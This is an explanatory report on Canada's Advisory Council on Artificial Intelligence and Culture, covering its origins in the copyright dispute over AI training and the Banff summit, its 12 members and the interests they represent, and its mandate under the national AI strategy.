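# Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture

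## Why Canada created an advisory council on AI and culture

On 19 November 2026, Marc Miller, Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, and Evan Solomon, Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, named the members of Canada's new Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture and convened its first meeting. Miller leads Canadian Heritage, the federal department for culture. The council advises the government and the cultural sector on how AI is affecting the arts, the media and the creative industries. Its 12 named members work in fields that include music, book publishing, film, video games and AI research, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026).

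The ministers had promised such a body eight months earlier, at the end of a summit in Banff, Alberta. By then the government had held two public consultations on copyright and AI without changing the law, and people in the cultural sector were complaining that nobody represented them in federal AI policymaking.

### The quarrel over training

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from very many existing works. During this learning stage, called training, developers gather works in bulk, often by scraping (automatically copying) them from websites, and then adjust a model until it can produce new material with similar patterns. Many of those works are under copyright. The owner of a work's copyright, such as a novelist, a newspaper publisher or a record label, is its rights holder.

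A music-industry witness told members of Parliament in October 2025 that companies had already scraped nearly every song ever written by a Canadian songwriter, according to University Affairs' *Leaders from the creative industries urge Parliament to act*. Outsiders can hardly check that claim because developers disclose little about their training data. The sector also objects to this secrecy.

The main dispute is over whether developers need permission to train AI on such material. AI companies have told the government that this training does not violate copyright, while creative-industry groups and unions want a licensing system, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported on the last day of the summit. Canadian news publishers had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in late 2024, and the court had not yet ruled.

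Two possible remedies come up often. A text and data mining exception to copyright would let people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Depending on its wording, it could cover AI training. Under collective licensing, one body grants permission and collects payment for many rights holders, so a developer signs a single agreement instead of thousands. The Canadian music business already uses this model through bodies such as the Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada (SOCAN).

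The government held its public Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence from October 2023 to January 2024. It asked how copyright should treat text and data mining, who should count as the author and owner of a work made with AI, and how much developers should disclose about the copyrighted works they use.

In its February 2025 summary of the responses, the government found no consensus on most issues, though many respondents wanted more transparency, according to E-TIPS Newsletter's *Government of Canada releases report on copyright and generative AI*. Technology companies objected that disclosure rules could expose sensitive data and disadvantage the Canadian AI industry. The law firm Cassels noted that the government promised only to "consider options" for making the position clearer. In an earlier round in 2021, respondents had thought it too early to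 comment on a technology still at an early stage, as the Government of Canada later recalled.

### Who had asked for a council

On 26 September 2025 the government opened another consultation, this time on a new national AI strategy, according to the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE), a cultural-sector group that had also taken part in the copyright consultation. Solomon also appointed an expert task force to advise on the strategy, but it included no one from the cultural industries.

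Marie-Julie Desrochers, the coalition's executive director, raised the omission on 6 October before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage. Desrochers said the coalition deeply regretted it, according to the House of Commons transcript. The committee's *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026) shows that other witnesses took up the complaint. Sven Buridans, of a federation of French-language cultural groups, said the sector was also missing from AI funding. Jonathan Roberge, who holds two research chairs on AI and digital technology in French, testified that Canadian Heritage had never given either chair a research mandate. The Indigenous Screen Office asked in a written brief for an AI advisory council of creators and leaders from Indigenous communities.

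The request closest to what the ministers eventually created came from the Cultural Policy Hub, a research and policy partnership at OCAD University, an art and design university in Toronto. Sheshjavani and La France (2025) wrote the Hub's *Submission to ISED* for the strategy consultation run by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department. They proposed a permanent "Cultural AI Advisory Council" and wanted ISED, through Solomon's office, to share responsibility for it with Canadian Heritage. Its members would come from music, publishing, film, Indigenous cultural organizations and university centres for AI ethics. They also proposed an annual summit on AI and culture.

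The government announced a summit within eleven weeks of that submission, and a council shared between the same two ministers followed. The resemblance is close, but it does not show that the Hub's paper was the source. Sheshjavani and La France listed their council among measures on skills and education, and wanted it to steer AI teaching, fellowships and assessments of AI's impact on culture. But the ministers gave their council a much looser advisory role.

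### The Banff summit

The first official description of the summit emphasized AI adoption. The Government of Canada's *Summit on artificial intelligence and culture to be held in Banff, Alberta* (2026), released on 14 January, listed four aims, none of which mentioned copyright or payment. Participants would explore how AI and culture interact and what that means for policy, connect the cultural sector with Canadian AI researchers and businesses, see responsible Canadian AI products they might adopt, and discuss the skills and training they needed. The CDCE held its own preparatory day in Ottawa on 11 February, under a title that began "Valuing Human Creativity" (CDCE, 2026).

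Copyright was on the programme when the National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture opened on 15 March. The three-day event was held at the Banff Centre for Arts and Creativity, which co-hosted it with the federal government. According to the Government of Canada's *What We Heard at The National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, 314 people took part. They included a youth delegation and people from cultural organizations, technology companies, universities, Indigenous organizations, labour groups and several levels of government.

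The organizers divided the programme into three themes:

- **Build** dealt with AI tools, infrastructure and partnerships that meet the needs of creators.
- **Protect** covered copyright, transparency and the protection of human creativity.
- **Empower** took in adoption, training and the readiness of cultural institutions.

Each theme had at least one opening talk, a panel and small-group discussions in which an expert guided roughly 20 to 35 people. Six of the culture council's 12 named members gave talks or sat on these panels.

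Distrust of how developers train AI came up under every theme. In the Build sessions, one participant said, "You can't have a tool that's based on stolen work." Others wanted creators involved from the start of a project and computing capacity under Canadian control. Under Protect, participants favoured a working licence market and often named collective licensing as a practical way to create one, although some noted that people did not even agree on what counts as "use" of a work. Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who heads an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, had already warned in a video address against broad text and data mining exceptions.

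Views of AI were mixed. Participants repeatedly cited an acrobatic performance by the troupe 7 Doigts de la Main, in which AI-generated visuals accompanied live performers, as an example of AI that supports artists without displacing them. In the Empower sessions, some people distinguished assistive AI, which they linked to productivity, from generative AI, which they linked more often to lost jobs. One participant described an AI system that her community was developing in a closed data environment under its own control. Many non-Indigenous participants saw Indigenous-led projects of this kind as models for everyone else.

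The report on the discussions is good evidence of which concerns came up, but weak evidence of how many people held them. Canadian Heritage used AI tools to transcribe and summarize the discussions, then reviewed and analysed the results. The organizers wrote the report with outside drafting help and showed it to a select group of participants before publication. They describe it as a non-exhaustive synthesis. Most of the quotations are anonymous, and there are no tallies of opinion, so a phrase such as "participants consistently" could mean a few dozen people or most of those present.

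The organizers listed 25 possible actions, from labels on AI-generated content to shared computing facilities, and stated under each theme that these "do not represent formal recommendations or consensus views". None of the 25 was to create an advisory council. The closest was for governments to coordinate better and convene "sustained dialogue" between the cultural and technology sectors.

The idea for the council came from the ministers, Miller and Solomon, who closed the summit on 17 March with an informal conversation on stage. Miller acknowledged that governments did not yet have all the answers on AI and culture. Solomon argued that the two sectors had to stop working in isolation and needed a lasting structure for working together. They then announced the council, which they called the AI and Culture Advisory Council at the time and which would report to both of them. Several participants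 welcomed the idea and asked for members from different regions and disciplines, including francophone and Indigenous people.

In that day's release, *Leaders, creators and innovators come together at Canada's first-ever national summit* (2026), the Government of Canada said the council would support both the protection of Canada's cultural industries and their opportunities for growth and innovation. It presented the council as "building on" the summit discussions.

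### The heritage committee's different answer

A month later the heritage committee published its own proposals, which pointed towards a different arrangement. It had held seven meetings between 6 October and 5 November 2025, heard 43 witnesses and received eight briefs. According to the minutes in the House of Commons' *CHPC Committee Meeting*, members had until 3 April 2026 to file dissenting or supplementary opinions. CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026) described the report as new on 16 April. The committee therefore heard all its testimony before the ministers' promise but published its report afterwards.

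In its *List of Recommendations*, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage proposed changes to the government's existing general Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. It recommended that the council set up a working group on culture, with experts from Quebec, Indigenous and Canadian cultural communities (Recommendation 5), and add at least two members from the cultural community, at least one of them from Quebec (Recommendation 6). None of the committee's 13 recommendations mentions the promised council on AI and culture.

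In Recommendation 11, the committee asked the general council, enlarged by those two new members, rather than the culture council, to work out how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI's help before it can receive copyright. A novelist who uses software to correct spelling has plainly written the book, while someone who types one line and receives a finished song has contributed far less. The committee wanted advice on where between such cases copyright should begin. This question concerns the output of AI systems, so an answer would not decide whether developers may train on other people's works.

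The committee's Recommendation 1 would require AI developers to disclose their training sources and to obtain a creator's consent before training on a work. It would also apply the Copyright Act to "AI-generated content", which could mean either that such content should receive copyright or that it must not infringe anyone else's. The difference matters because witnesses had opposed copyright for purely machine-made output. In a supplementary opinion, the committee's Conservative members warned against overregulation and argued for rules on harmful uses of AI rather than on the technology.

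The ministers' plan and the committee's are compatible. The ministers' separate council gives culture its own forum, while the committee's proposal for seats on the general council would have let cultural members take part in discussions of other subjects. The committee asked the government for a comprehensive response to its report. A search in early December 2026 found no published response, though one may exist.

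### Timeline, January to November 2026

Between the promise and the appointments, the government launched a national AI strategy and a separate AI council. Solomon told a parliamentary committee that he and the prime minister had launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June (House of Commons transcript). The 13-member Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence followed in October (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*). The strategy had been public for more than five months when the culture council first met, so the new members were left to advise on how to carry it out.

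| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January | The government announces a summit on AI and culture, then planned for 16 and 17 March. |
| 11 February | The CDCE holds its preparatory day at the National Arts Centre in Ottawa. |
| 15 March | The summit opens in Banff. |
| 17 March | Miller and Solomon promise an AI and Culture Advisory Council as the summit closes. |
| Mid-April | The heritage committee publishes its report on AI and the creative industries. |
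| 4 June | The prime minister and Solomon launch AI for All. |
| After 4 June (exact date not stated) | The government publishes its report on the summit. |
| 2 October | The government launches the National Council. |
| 19 November | Miller and Solomon name the culture council's members and convene its first meeting. |

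## The 12 named members and the reported figure of 14

Canadian Heritage published the official list of 12 members on 19 November, with an organization beside each name. Legree (2026) also counted 12 experts that day in *Music Publishers CEO, academics appointed to federal council for AI and culture*. Five days later, the University of Ottawa gave the same total in *Jeremy de Beer to help Canada navigate the complex impact of AI*, a notice about one of the new members.

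Since the spring, the plan had been for the council to have 12 members. The Canadian League of Composers (CLC) left Banff expecting 12 rotating members, according to its *National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture*. The Independent Media Arts Alliance (IMAA) reported the same number to its own members in April, in its *Summary of National Summit on AI and Culture* (2026).

The figure of 14 comes from the technology news site BetaKit. Its article *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*, published on 20 November 2026, gives the figure twice but names only five members and links to the Canadian Heritage release for the rest. That release was last modified on 19 November, so BetaKit was probably linking to the same 12 names. A search in early December 2026 found no correction and no news of anyone joining or leaving the council. No published source explains the difference.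 BetaKit may have added the two ministers to the 12 members, but that is a guess.

### Who the members are

Canadian Heritage gave the members' organizations but not their job titles. The Government of Canada report on the Banff summit lists the job titles of the six members who spoke there.

| Member | Post | Organization | Theme of Banff session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Bischoff | Director of policy | Directors Guild of Canada, a union for directors and other screen workers | Empower |
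| Jeremy de Beer | Professor of law | University of Ottawa | None |
| Jonathan Dewar | Chief executive | First Nations Information Governance Centre, which runs surveys and teaches data governance | None |
| Stéphanie Hénault | Director of legal affairs | Association nationale des éditeurs de livres (ANEL), for French-language book publishers | Protect |
| Yves Jacquier | Executive director | Ubisoft La Forge, a research lab of the video game company Ubisoft | Build |
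| Samantha Kaine | Founder and head | Independent Media Producers Association of Creative Talent (IMPACT), which fights racism in the screen industries | None |
| Pascale Landry | Director general | Compétence Culture, which works on skills in Quebec's cultural sector | Empower |
| Margaret McGuffin | Chief executive | Music Publishers Canada, a trade association | Build |
| Brenda O'Farrell | Not given in the release | Consortium of Official Language Minority Community Media; Quebec Community Newspapers Association | None |
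| Sean Power | Chief executive and co-founder | Musical AI, a music-licensing technology company | Protect |
| Amor Provins | Not given in the release | Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), an AI research institute | None |
| Afsoon Soudi | Not given in the release | Creative AI Hub, Toronto Metropolitan University | None |

Hénault's association, ANEL, brings together the vast majority of Quebec and French-Canadian publishing houses, according to its brief to the heritage committee, *Effects of Technological Advances in Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2025). In an October 2025 position paper that lists Hénault as a contact, ANEL (2025) asked the government to encourage voluntary licences for text and data mining in AI training. It wants authors and publishers to keep the right to refuse, and it opposed a compulsory licence, which would let developers use books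 without the owner's agreement as long as they paid.

The association also has a stake in how licences are run. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Hénault told members of Parliament in 2024 that ANEL and Quebec's writers' union had co-founded Copibec, which manages copyright and royalties for users and rights holders. Copibec would be a natural candidate to run a collective licence for French-language books.

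McGuffin represents music publishers, which own or manage the rights to songs rather than to recordings. In Banff, McGuffin joined the panel on building AI tools, where the other speakers included Jacquier and the head of Amii.

Bischoff trained in copyright and audiovisual law and leads the Directors Guild's work on AI, according to the Banff Media Festival's *Samuel Bischoff*. The Guild represents over 7,000 people, including directors, editors and designers. Bischoff and the Guild's president, Warren Sonoda, appeared before the heritage committee in November 2025. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence* (2025), the Guild opposes any text and data mining exception and asks that developers get authors' consent before training on their work, instead of leaving authors to opt out. It also urges Canadian Heritage to set rules and guidelines immediately,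 to make up for the slow pace of legislation. An advisory council with access to the minister could help with that.

Ubisoft, Jacquier's employer, has interests on both sides of the training dispute because it has reasons to want both capable AI models and strong copyright. Paul Fogolin, who heads the Entertainment Software Association of Canada, told the same hearing that Ubisoft was experimenting with generative AI for non-player characters, which no human controls. He said a writer defines a character's personality, history and motives as a model, and players can then interact with the character more naturally. Fogolin also called intellectual property "the product itself" for games companies. This was the trade association's account of the industry, and Jacquier may see things differently.

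Power's company, Musical AI, has a more direct commercial interest because its business depends on AI developers paying for music. If the law let developers train on recordings for free, fewer would need what the company sells.

Among the members who do not work for an industry body, de Beer has the most obvious expertise in copyright law. According to the University of Ottawa, de Beer holds a Canada Research Chair in innovation and intellectual property law, has worked with the United Nations, the African Union and the European Commission, and has researched open collaborative innovation, in which people develop ideas by sharing them. That research could make de Beer more open to copyright exceptions than the publishers are, but de Beer took no side on AI training in the statement on the appointment.

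Provins and Soudi also come from research institutions, and both institutions had other people on the programme in Banff: Cam Linke, the chief executive of Amii, and Owais Lightwala, who directs a programme at Toronto Metropolitan University's Creative School.

In Banff, Landry presented a Compétence Culture survey of 500 people in Quebec's cultural sector and the AI skills they needed. IMAA, whose national director was in the audience, dated the survey to 2024 and said it found overwhelming ambivalence about bringing AI into everyday work. Respondents did not understand the technology well and worried about privacy and ethics. Attitudes may have changed since the survey.

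Dewar's expertise is in data about First Nations people, and only partly in the arts. The First Nations Information Governance Centre runs national surveys, including a long-standing health survey, and teaches the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession, according to CCA's *Jonathan Dewar*. It has operated under a mandate from the chiefs of the Assembly of First Nations since 2009 but describes itself as apolitical and technical, according to InDigital Insights' *Jonathan Dewar on the OCAP Principles, research and data sovereignty*. Dewar's closest public contribution to the training debate concerns privacy. A conference session described in the IAPP's *Respecting and Upholding First Nations Data Sovereignty* contrasted Canadian privacy law, which protects individuals, with the rights that First Nations hold collectively. Copyright raises a similar difficulty because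 it usually belongs to an identifiable author or company, which a community's stories may not have.

Kaine is a film and television producer whose credits include two award-winning short films and a six-part documentary series about cyclists in Ethiopia, according to *Samantha Kaine*, a 2021 biography from All Access. Kaine founded IMPACT to combat racism against Black, Indigenous and other producers of colour and to win them fairer access to funding. A search in early December 2026 found no published position on AI from Kaine.

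O'Farrell comes from local news. The consortium brings together community media that serve Canada's official-language minorities, who are English speakers in Quebec and French speakers elsewhere. Like the large publishers suing OpenAI, these outlets own the copyright in their reporting, but a small local paper could hardly pay for such a lawsuit.

### Which interests have seats

Sorted by the main work of their organizations, the members divide as follows:

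- **Research:** de Beer, Provins and Soudi.
- **Rights holders' associations:** Hénault and McGuffin.
- **Technology companies:** Jacquier and Power.
- **Labour:** Bischoff.
- **Training and skills:** Landry.
- **First Nations data governance:** Dewar.
- **Official-language minority media:** O'Farrell.
- **Producers who face racism:** Kaine.

Five of the 12 members come from organizations that hold copyright on some scale or represent businesses that do. Only two of them were counted above as speaking for rights holders. Of the other three, community newspapers own their articles, independent producers often own their films, and Ubisoft owns some of the best-selling games made in Canada. The Directors Guild is a union, but it told the heritage committee that directors and writers are the primary authors of a film, so it too approaches AI training as an authors' representative.

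The technology members do little to offset this. Musical AI profits from licensing and Ubisoft from its own copyrights, so neither company is an obvious advocate for free use of other people's work. Researchers often want easier access to data, and those at Amii might well too, but the release does not include Provins's views. No member comes from an organization known mainly for defending AI training without permission.

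On copyright, the members with published positions lean towards requiring permission, but the balance looks different on the use of AI. Jacquier, Landry, Power, Provins and Soudi all come from organizations that develop AI, study it or help people work with it, and the Directors Guild told the heritage committee that its members had "always been innovators". The council may therefore find it easier to agree on tools and training courses than its reputation as a forum for aggrieved creators would suggest.

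Of the 18 people who gave the opening talks or sat on the panels in Banff, not counting moderators, six were members of the council, two under each theme. Two more members, from Amii and Toronto Metropolitan University, bring the number whose institutions had a speaker there to eight. The even split between themes may be deliberate or a coincidence, but the ministers clearly drew heavily on people their departments had already met.

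IMAA's national director complained that few of those invited to the Banff summit came from or represented equity-seeking communities, meaning groups that face barriers to equal treatment, and that several people from these communities had to argue for their own inclusion. The Disability Screen Office was the only disability organization there, even though disabled people have long used AI tools. The appointments address part of this criticism, since Kaine and Dewar both work for groups that the cultural industries have often left out, and neither was among the summit's 18 speakers. However, no disability organization is on the list of the council's named members.

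French-language culture is well covered, as participants in Banff had wanted, with Hénault representing publishers and Landry running a Quebec organization. The Directors Guild of Canada hired Bischoff in 2018 to focus on the francophone market from Montreal, according to its *Samuel Bischoff joins the DGC as Public Affairs Manager* (2018). Indigenous representation is thinner. The list includes one First Nations organization, which specializes in data, but no Inuit or Métis organization and no Indigenous arts body, such as the Indigenous Screen Office.

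### Who is missing

The companies that build large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and the Toronto firm Cohere, have no seat. Many creators will be glad of that, but the council will need another way to find out from these companies what went into their training data and what they would pay for a licence. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that works on safer AI, is not on the list either, though its general counsel was on the Protect panel in Banff.

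Performers are a more surprising omission. Summit participants raised voice cloning and digital replicas, which imitate a performer's voice or likeness, and some doubted that existing law fully covers them. In May 2025 the performers' union, the Alliance of Canadian Cinema, Television and Radio Artists (ACTRA), told the federal broadcasting regulator that AI-created material should never count as Canadian content, Global News reported. Its president said members had already lost work to AI, which was widely used in dubbing. The Directors Guild shares some of these worries, but its members work behind the camera, and rules that protect their films may not protect actors' voices.

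Screenwriters have no seat of their own. The Writers Guild of Canada (2025), which has more than 2,500 members writing in English, had written to Solomon during the strategy consultation. Book authors and songwriters are in a similar position, because ANEL and Music Publishers Canada represent publishers. Authors and publishers usually agree that developers should pay, but they may disagree about how to share the money or whether a publisher should be able to license a book for training when the author objects.

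Two of the most vocal campaigners in Banff also lack seats. Andrea Kokonis, the chief legal officer of SOCAN, and Marie-Julie Desrochers of the CDCE gave the opening talks on protection. The CLC reported loud applause when they called for a licensing system. According to SOCAN Magazine, SOCAN's campaign against new copyright exceptions for AI training had more than 8,600 signatories by then. The ministers have explained their choice only by citing the members' expertise and experience. They may have wanted to avoid the most committed campaigners, or may have thought that McGuffin and Hénault already covered the same ground.

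Nobody on the list represents visual artists, although image generators were among the first AI products to compete with working artists. Museums, libraries and archives have no representative either. One of the 25 possible actions from Banff was to train Canadian AI systems on archival collections, with safeguards for consent and intellectual property, and these institutions hold many of those collections. Dewar was a vice-president of the Canadian Museum of History, responsible for collections, research, exhibitions and repatriation, according to FNIGC's *Jonathan Dewar, PhD*. But Dewar now runs a different kind of organization and does not represent museums.

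Twelve members cannot represent every art form, and a council large enough to do so would be hard to run. Membership will rotate, so groups without a seat in November 2026 may get one later. Until then, the lack of a seat matters most for groups, such as performers and authors, whose interests differ from those of the members closest to them.

### Organized interests or independent experts

Few reactions to the appointments have been published. De Beer, the only member whose reaction turned up in a search in early December 2026, expressed delight at being able to "better support Canadian creators and cultural industries" as they deal with AI. BetaKit saw the council as another attempt by the government to balance its early enthusiasm for AI with caution as public opinion shifts. IMAA had responded more coolly when the council was promised in March. Its national director called the promise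 "a somewhat anti-climactic ending" to two days of work but welcomed the prospect of meeting again.

It is unclear whether the members sit as delegates or as individuals. Canadian Heritage listed an organization beside every name, which suggests they are delegates, but wrote that the ministers had selected people for their expertise and experience. The difference will matter when the council discusses a compromise. For example, someone might propose letting developers train on any published book if they pay into a fund for authors and publishers. De Beer could judge this proposal on its merits, but Hénault, if speaking for ANEL, would have to oppose it because the association has already rejected compulsory licences.

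There are still good reasons to include organized interests. Their staff know what existing contracts allow, which collective licences work and what their members will refuse. The organizations can also help carry out what they agree to. A voluntary licensing scheme is of little use to a developer unless most publishers join, and ANEL is far better placed than a professor to persuade them. Their interests are also easy to see, so readers of the council's advice can allow for them.

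Some campaigners also want this kind of representation on the National Council. AI by All's open letter from October 2026, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, calls for permanent representation there for civil society, Indigenous peoples and equity-seeking communities. The letter's website showed no signatures, so it is evidence that someone made the argument, but not that many people support it.

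The main objection is that organizations represent only their members. Eric Chan, a digital artist who works as EEPMON and was the first creator in residence at Library and Archives Canada, contradicted the Directors Guild at the same committee hearing. He called generative AI a matter of "accessibility, not piracy" and argued that artists had always learned by copying. This may be a minority view among Canadian artists. But a council made up largely of associations will seldom hear it from an artist, because people who don't mind others reusing their work have little reason to form a lobby. Audiences are in a similar position, since they have an interest in cheap and varied culture but no seat on the council.

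Collective licensing could also bring business to Copibec, which Hénault's association helped to found, and to Power's company. These connections don't make their advice wrong, and both members probably know more about licensing than most of the council. But when they recommend collective licensing, the ministers will need a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain from it.

The Quebec government's advisory committee on the discoverability of cultural content, which began by looking at how easily people find Quebec works online, is smaller, with four members. Its second report, *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA* (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2026), lists them by name, without organizations. Four people can agree on a text more easily than 12, and none of these four needs a board's approval. The members addressed the report, on Quebec's cultural sovereignty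 in the age of AI, to the province's culture minister on 17 June.

The four experts who are independent of organizations are not necessarily neutral. Louise Beaudoin, the first of them, is a former Quebec culture minister from the sovereigntist Parti Québécois and presumably has convictions about cultural sovereignty. The four also don't represent a membership, so if they propose a licensing scheme, someone else must persuade publishers and record labels to take part.

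The culture council mixes the two models, with more weight on organizations. Only three of its 12 members come from universities or research institutes, and only de Beer has a published record as an independent specialist in copyright. This mix is reasonable for working out terms that publishers, directors and games companies could all accept, but weaker for disputed questions of fact, such as how much money licensing would bring to individual creators, because several members' organizations have already committed to an answer.

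## What the council is asked to do, and what is left open

The government has described the culture council's task twice, in March and November 2026. The second description ties the council's work to AI for All, a strategy the government published between those dates.

### Two versions of the mandate

The Government of Canada release from March and the Canadian Heritage release from November share much of their wording. In both, the council is there to help the government and the sector "navigate the rapid changes" brought by AI, and to provide "ongoing advice and insight". The releases differ on what this advice is for.

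| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of the advice | To support both protection and growth | To "guide implementation of Canada's National AI Strategy" |
| The sector's difficulties | "the protection of Canada's cultural industries" | "the unique challenges facing the sector" |
| The hoped-for benefits | "opportunities for growth and innovation" | "opportunities for adoption and innovation" |

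Protection is a goal, so the council could judge a policy by how well it protects the cultural industries. Naming a challenge sets no such goal, and advice on it could lead to a training course as easily as to a new law. The change from growth to adoption also matters, because adoption means using AI, while a publisher can grow without using it by selling licences to AI developers.

The new wording matches *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), whose central claim is that "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians". The federal government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent.

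But the change does not show that the ministers have given up on protection. They could hardly have asked the council in March to guide a strategy they had not yet published. In the November release, Canadian Heritage also wrote that creators must have a voice in ensuring that AI "protects Canadian creativity and diversity of expressions", and Solomon spoke of protecting "the value of human creativity". A press release is also a poor guide to a council's limits, because officials write it to announce something, not to set rules. The November wording is better evidence of where the ministers want the council to start than of what its members may raise.

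### What the strategy offers culture

AI for All devotes one of its 50 pages to Canadian identity, culture and inclusion, and that page ends with four commitments. One is the Creative Technology Program, described below. The other three concern the French language, accessible AI and the use of gender-based analysis in AI policy. In *What now?*, an essay for the Cultural Policy Hub, Wilhelm (2026) called those three a bare minimum because the government already had obligations in each area.

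The government promised to work on the adoption of tools that protect and promote French, in Quebec and in francophone communities elsewhere. AI systems within government must perform equally well in English and French. The government also wants AI to capture French idioms, expressions and cultural contexts. A model learns the French of Quebec mainly from what people have written or recorded there, and publishers, broadcasters and newspapers own much of the recent material. The council will therefore have trouble advising on French-language tools without discussing whose work developers may use, and on what terms.

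The government promised to support Indigenous-led AI projects that strengthen Indigenous languages and cultural expression, building on programs at Canadian Heritage, the National Research Council and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It also mentioned shared training standards for Indigenous data, and AI systems for cultural heritage. The hard questions are about who has authority over the material. If a developer wanted to train a speech model on a national archive's recordings of elders speaking a language that few people still speak, the archive, the speakers' families and the community might each expect to decide. The OCAP principles favour the community when it is a First Nation, but the council would have to look outside its membership for Inuit and Métis views.

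The strategy mentions watermarking briefly, in the government's promise to work on transparency, "including capabilities like watermarking of AI-generated content". A watermark is a signal in a file that software can detect, though people often cannot. It could help a listener find out that a song was made by AI, but not which songs the AI had learned from. Creators have asked for both kinds of information, and the strategy covers only the first. Someone must also decide how much AI a work can contain before it needs a label. A film whose editor used AI to remove background noise is very different from one with an AI-generated cast. The council has members from film, games and music who could help set that threshold.

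Most of the strategy's money is for things other than culture, which is not one of its five priority sectors (health, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics). The government set aside $200 million for the first "AI mission", a large project aimed at a public problem, which is in health care. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer (2026), in *Canada's National AI Strategy*, another analysis for the Cultural Policy Hub, suggested that a later mission could be for arts, culture and heritage. But the government promised the later missions to "other priority sectors", so it would first have to add culture to the list or make an exception.

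Cultural businesses may still benefit from the general programs, which include a $500 million initiative to help small and medium-sized firms finance AI tools and an extra $700 million for affordable computing power. A games studio could probably use both, but a self-employed illustrator might not fit a program designed for companies. The council could usefully find out how many people in the sector have that problem.

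The strategy's plans for data begin with health records and do not mention cultural data, as Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer pointed out. Among related announcements, the government's March release listed a separate partnership with Mila to guide a cultural data strategy for AI. Neither version of the mandate gives the council a part in that work, even though several members know the subject well.

Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer also found that the government had not yet set out who would be responsible for each policy, what each department would spend or when results were due. They wrote before the ministers named the council's members, and some of this may have been settled since. If it has not, the council will guide the implementation of commitments that no department clearly has to carry out.

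### Whether copyright is within the mandate

AI for All mentions neither the culture council nor copyright. It discusses intellectual property, but as something Canadian AI companies own and need help to sell. Solomon's office had said in summer 2025 that it planned to address copyright in the strategy, according to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*. Cultural groups and news publishers criticized the omission.

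The November mandate probably covers copyright, although a strict reader could conclude that it doesn't, because the council is to guide a strategy that does not deal with the subject. The sector has complained most often about training without permission, so this surely counts among the "unique challenges facing the sector". The ministers also appointed a copyright professor and two representatives of publishers, which would be odd if they wanted the council to avoid copyright.

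The government also promised, in the strategy's conclusion, to keep reviewing and updating the plan. Taleeb Noormohamed, Solomon's parliamentary secretary, told Global News that it was a "living document" and that work on copyright was continuing, including in conversations between Solomon and Miller. He named some of the difficulties, such as how to work out compensation and whether to seek each creator's explicit consent, but gave no timetable. The council could therefore propose a section on copyright for the next version, although the government has not said when it will publish one.

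Miller's remarks in Banff suggest that fewer options are open. According to the CLC, Miller would not say publicly whether he ruled out a text and data mining exception, but he said that he did not intend to reopen the Copyright Act and that creators must be compensated. If he keeps to this, Parliament will add neither an exception nor a new consent requirement to the Act. Payment would then have to come from voluntary licences, court rulings on the existing law or some separate measure. The council could do most on voluntary licensing, because it needs no amendment and the council already includes people who represent the sellers of licences.

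Those remarks are limited evidence. They come from a composers' group with a stake in the outcome, and Miller made them before the heritage committee recommended a consent requirement. Noormohamed's later comments do not rule out a change of plan.

### The Creative Technology Program

The only money the strategy sets aside for creators is $50 million for a Creative Technology Program, which will support them "in using AI on their own terms". The strategy describes the program in one sentence, and the government did not say when it would start, how long it would last, which department would run it or who could apply.

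The phrase "on their own terms" could cover very different programs. The government could subsidize software subscriptions and short courses, which would reach many people quickly, but much of the money might go to large AI companies whose training practices the same creators object to. Or it could pay for a dance company, a publisher or a First Nation to build tools from its own archive. That would give the people involved more control, but each project would cost more and fewer people would benefit. A council with these members could help the government choose between these approaches, and Landry's survey and Jacquier's experience at Ubisoft would both be relevant.

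The federal government made cultural groups a similar promise earlier, of $50 million over four years. According to Wilhelm, the funding was due to start in 2024–25 as part of a skills initiative under the federal employment department. The money never became available to the sector. Wilhelm reported that people assumed it was lost to the spending cuts that Prime Minister Mark Carney required of all departments in 2025, but the cause is unconfirmed.

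The earlier money was apparently meant to come through the Sectoral Workforce Solutions Program, which pays for training in particular sectors. The trade publication Playback asked the department how that program would support creative workers, but received no response before publishing *Federal government invests $2.4 billion in artificial intelligence* (2024). The new program is specifically for creators, which should make it harder to lose among other priorities, but it is as short of detail as the earlier promise was.

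Budget 2026 has since provided $4 billion for culture, including large sums for national museums and the public broadcaster, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney highlights largest culture investment in Canadian history* (2026). The Creative Technology Program would equal little more than 1 per cent of that total, and it is unclear whether the budget includes any money for it.

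Searches in English and French on 6 December 2026 found no further details of the program and no role in it for the council. The November mandate is broad enough to allow a role, since the program is part of the strategy that the council is to help implement. If the council were given one, some members could be advising on the rules for grants that their own organizations want, because Compétence Culture, Amii, the Creative AI Hub and Musical AI all do work that a program of this kind might fund.

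### How the council works

Neither version of the mandate gives the council power to decide, regulate or spend. It cannot order a developer to disclose its training data, approve a grant or set the price of a licence. The ministers can ask for its advice but do not have to follow it.

The ministers said in Banff that the council would report to both of them, and the Government of Canada called it a "joint initiative". Cultural groups already had a minister who listened to them, but Solomon was responsible for AI policy. The joint arrangement helps them because the council's advice will at least reach Solomon, who launched the strategy. But each minister can leave a difficult recommendation to the other. If the council asked for public money to set up a licensing body, for instance, Miller might see it as AI policy and Solomon as cultural policy.

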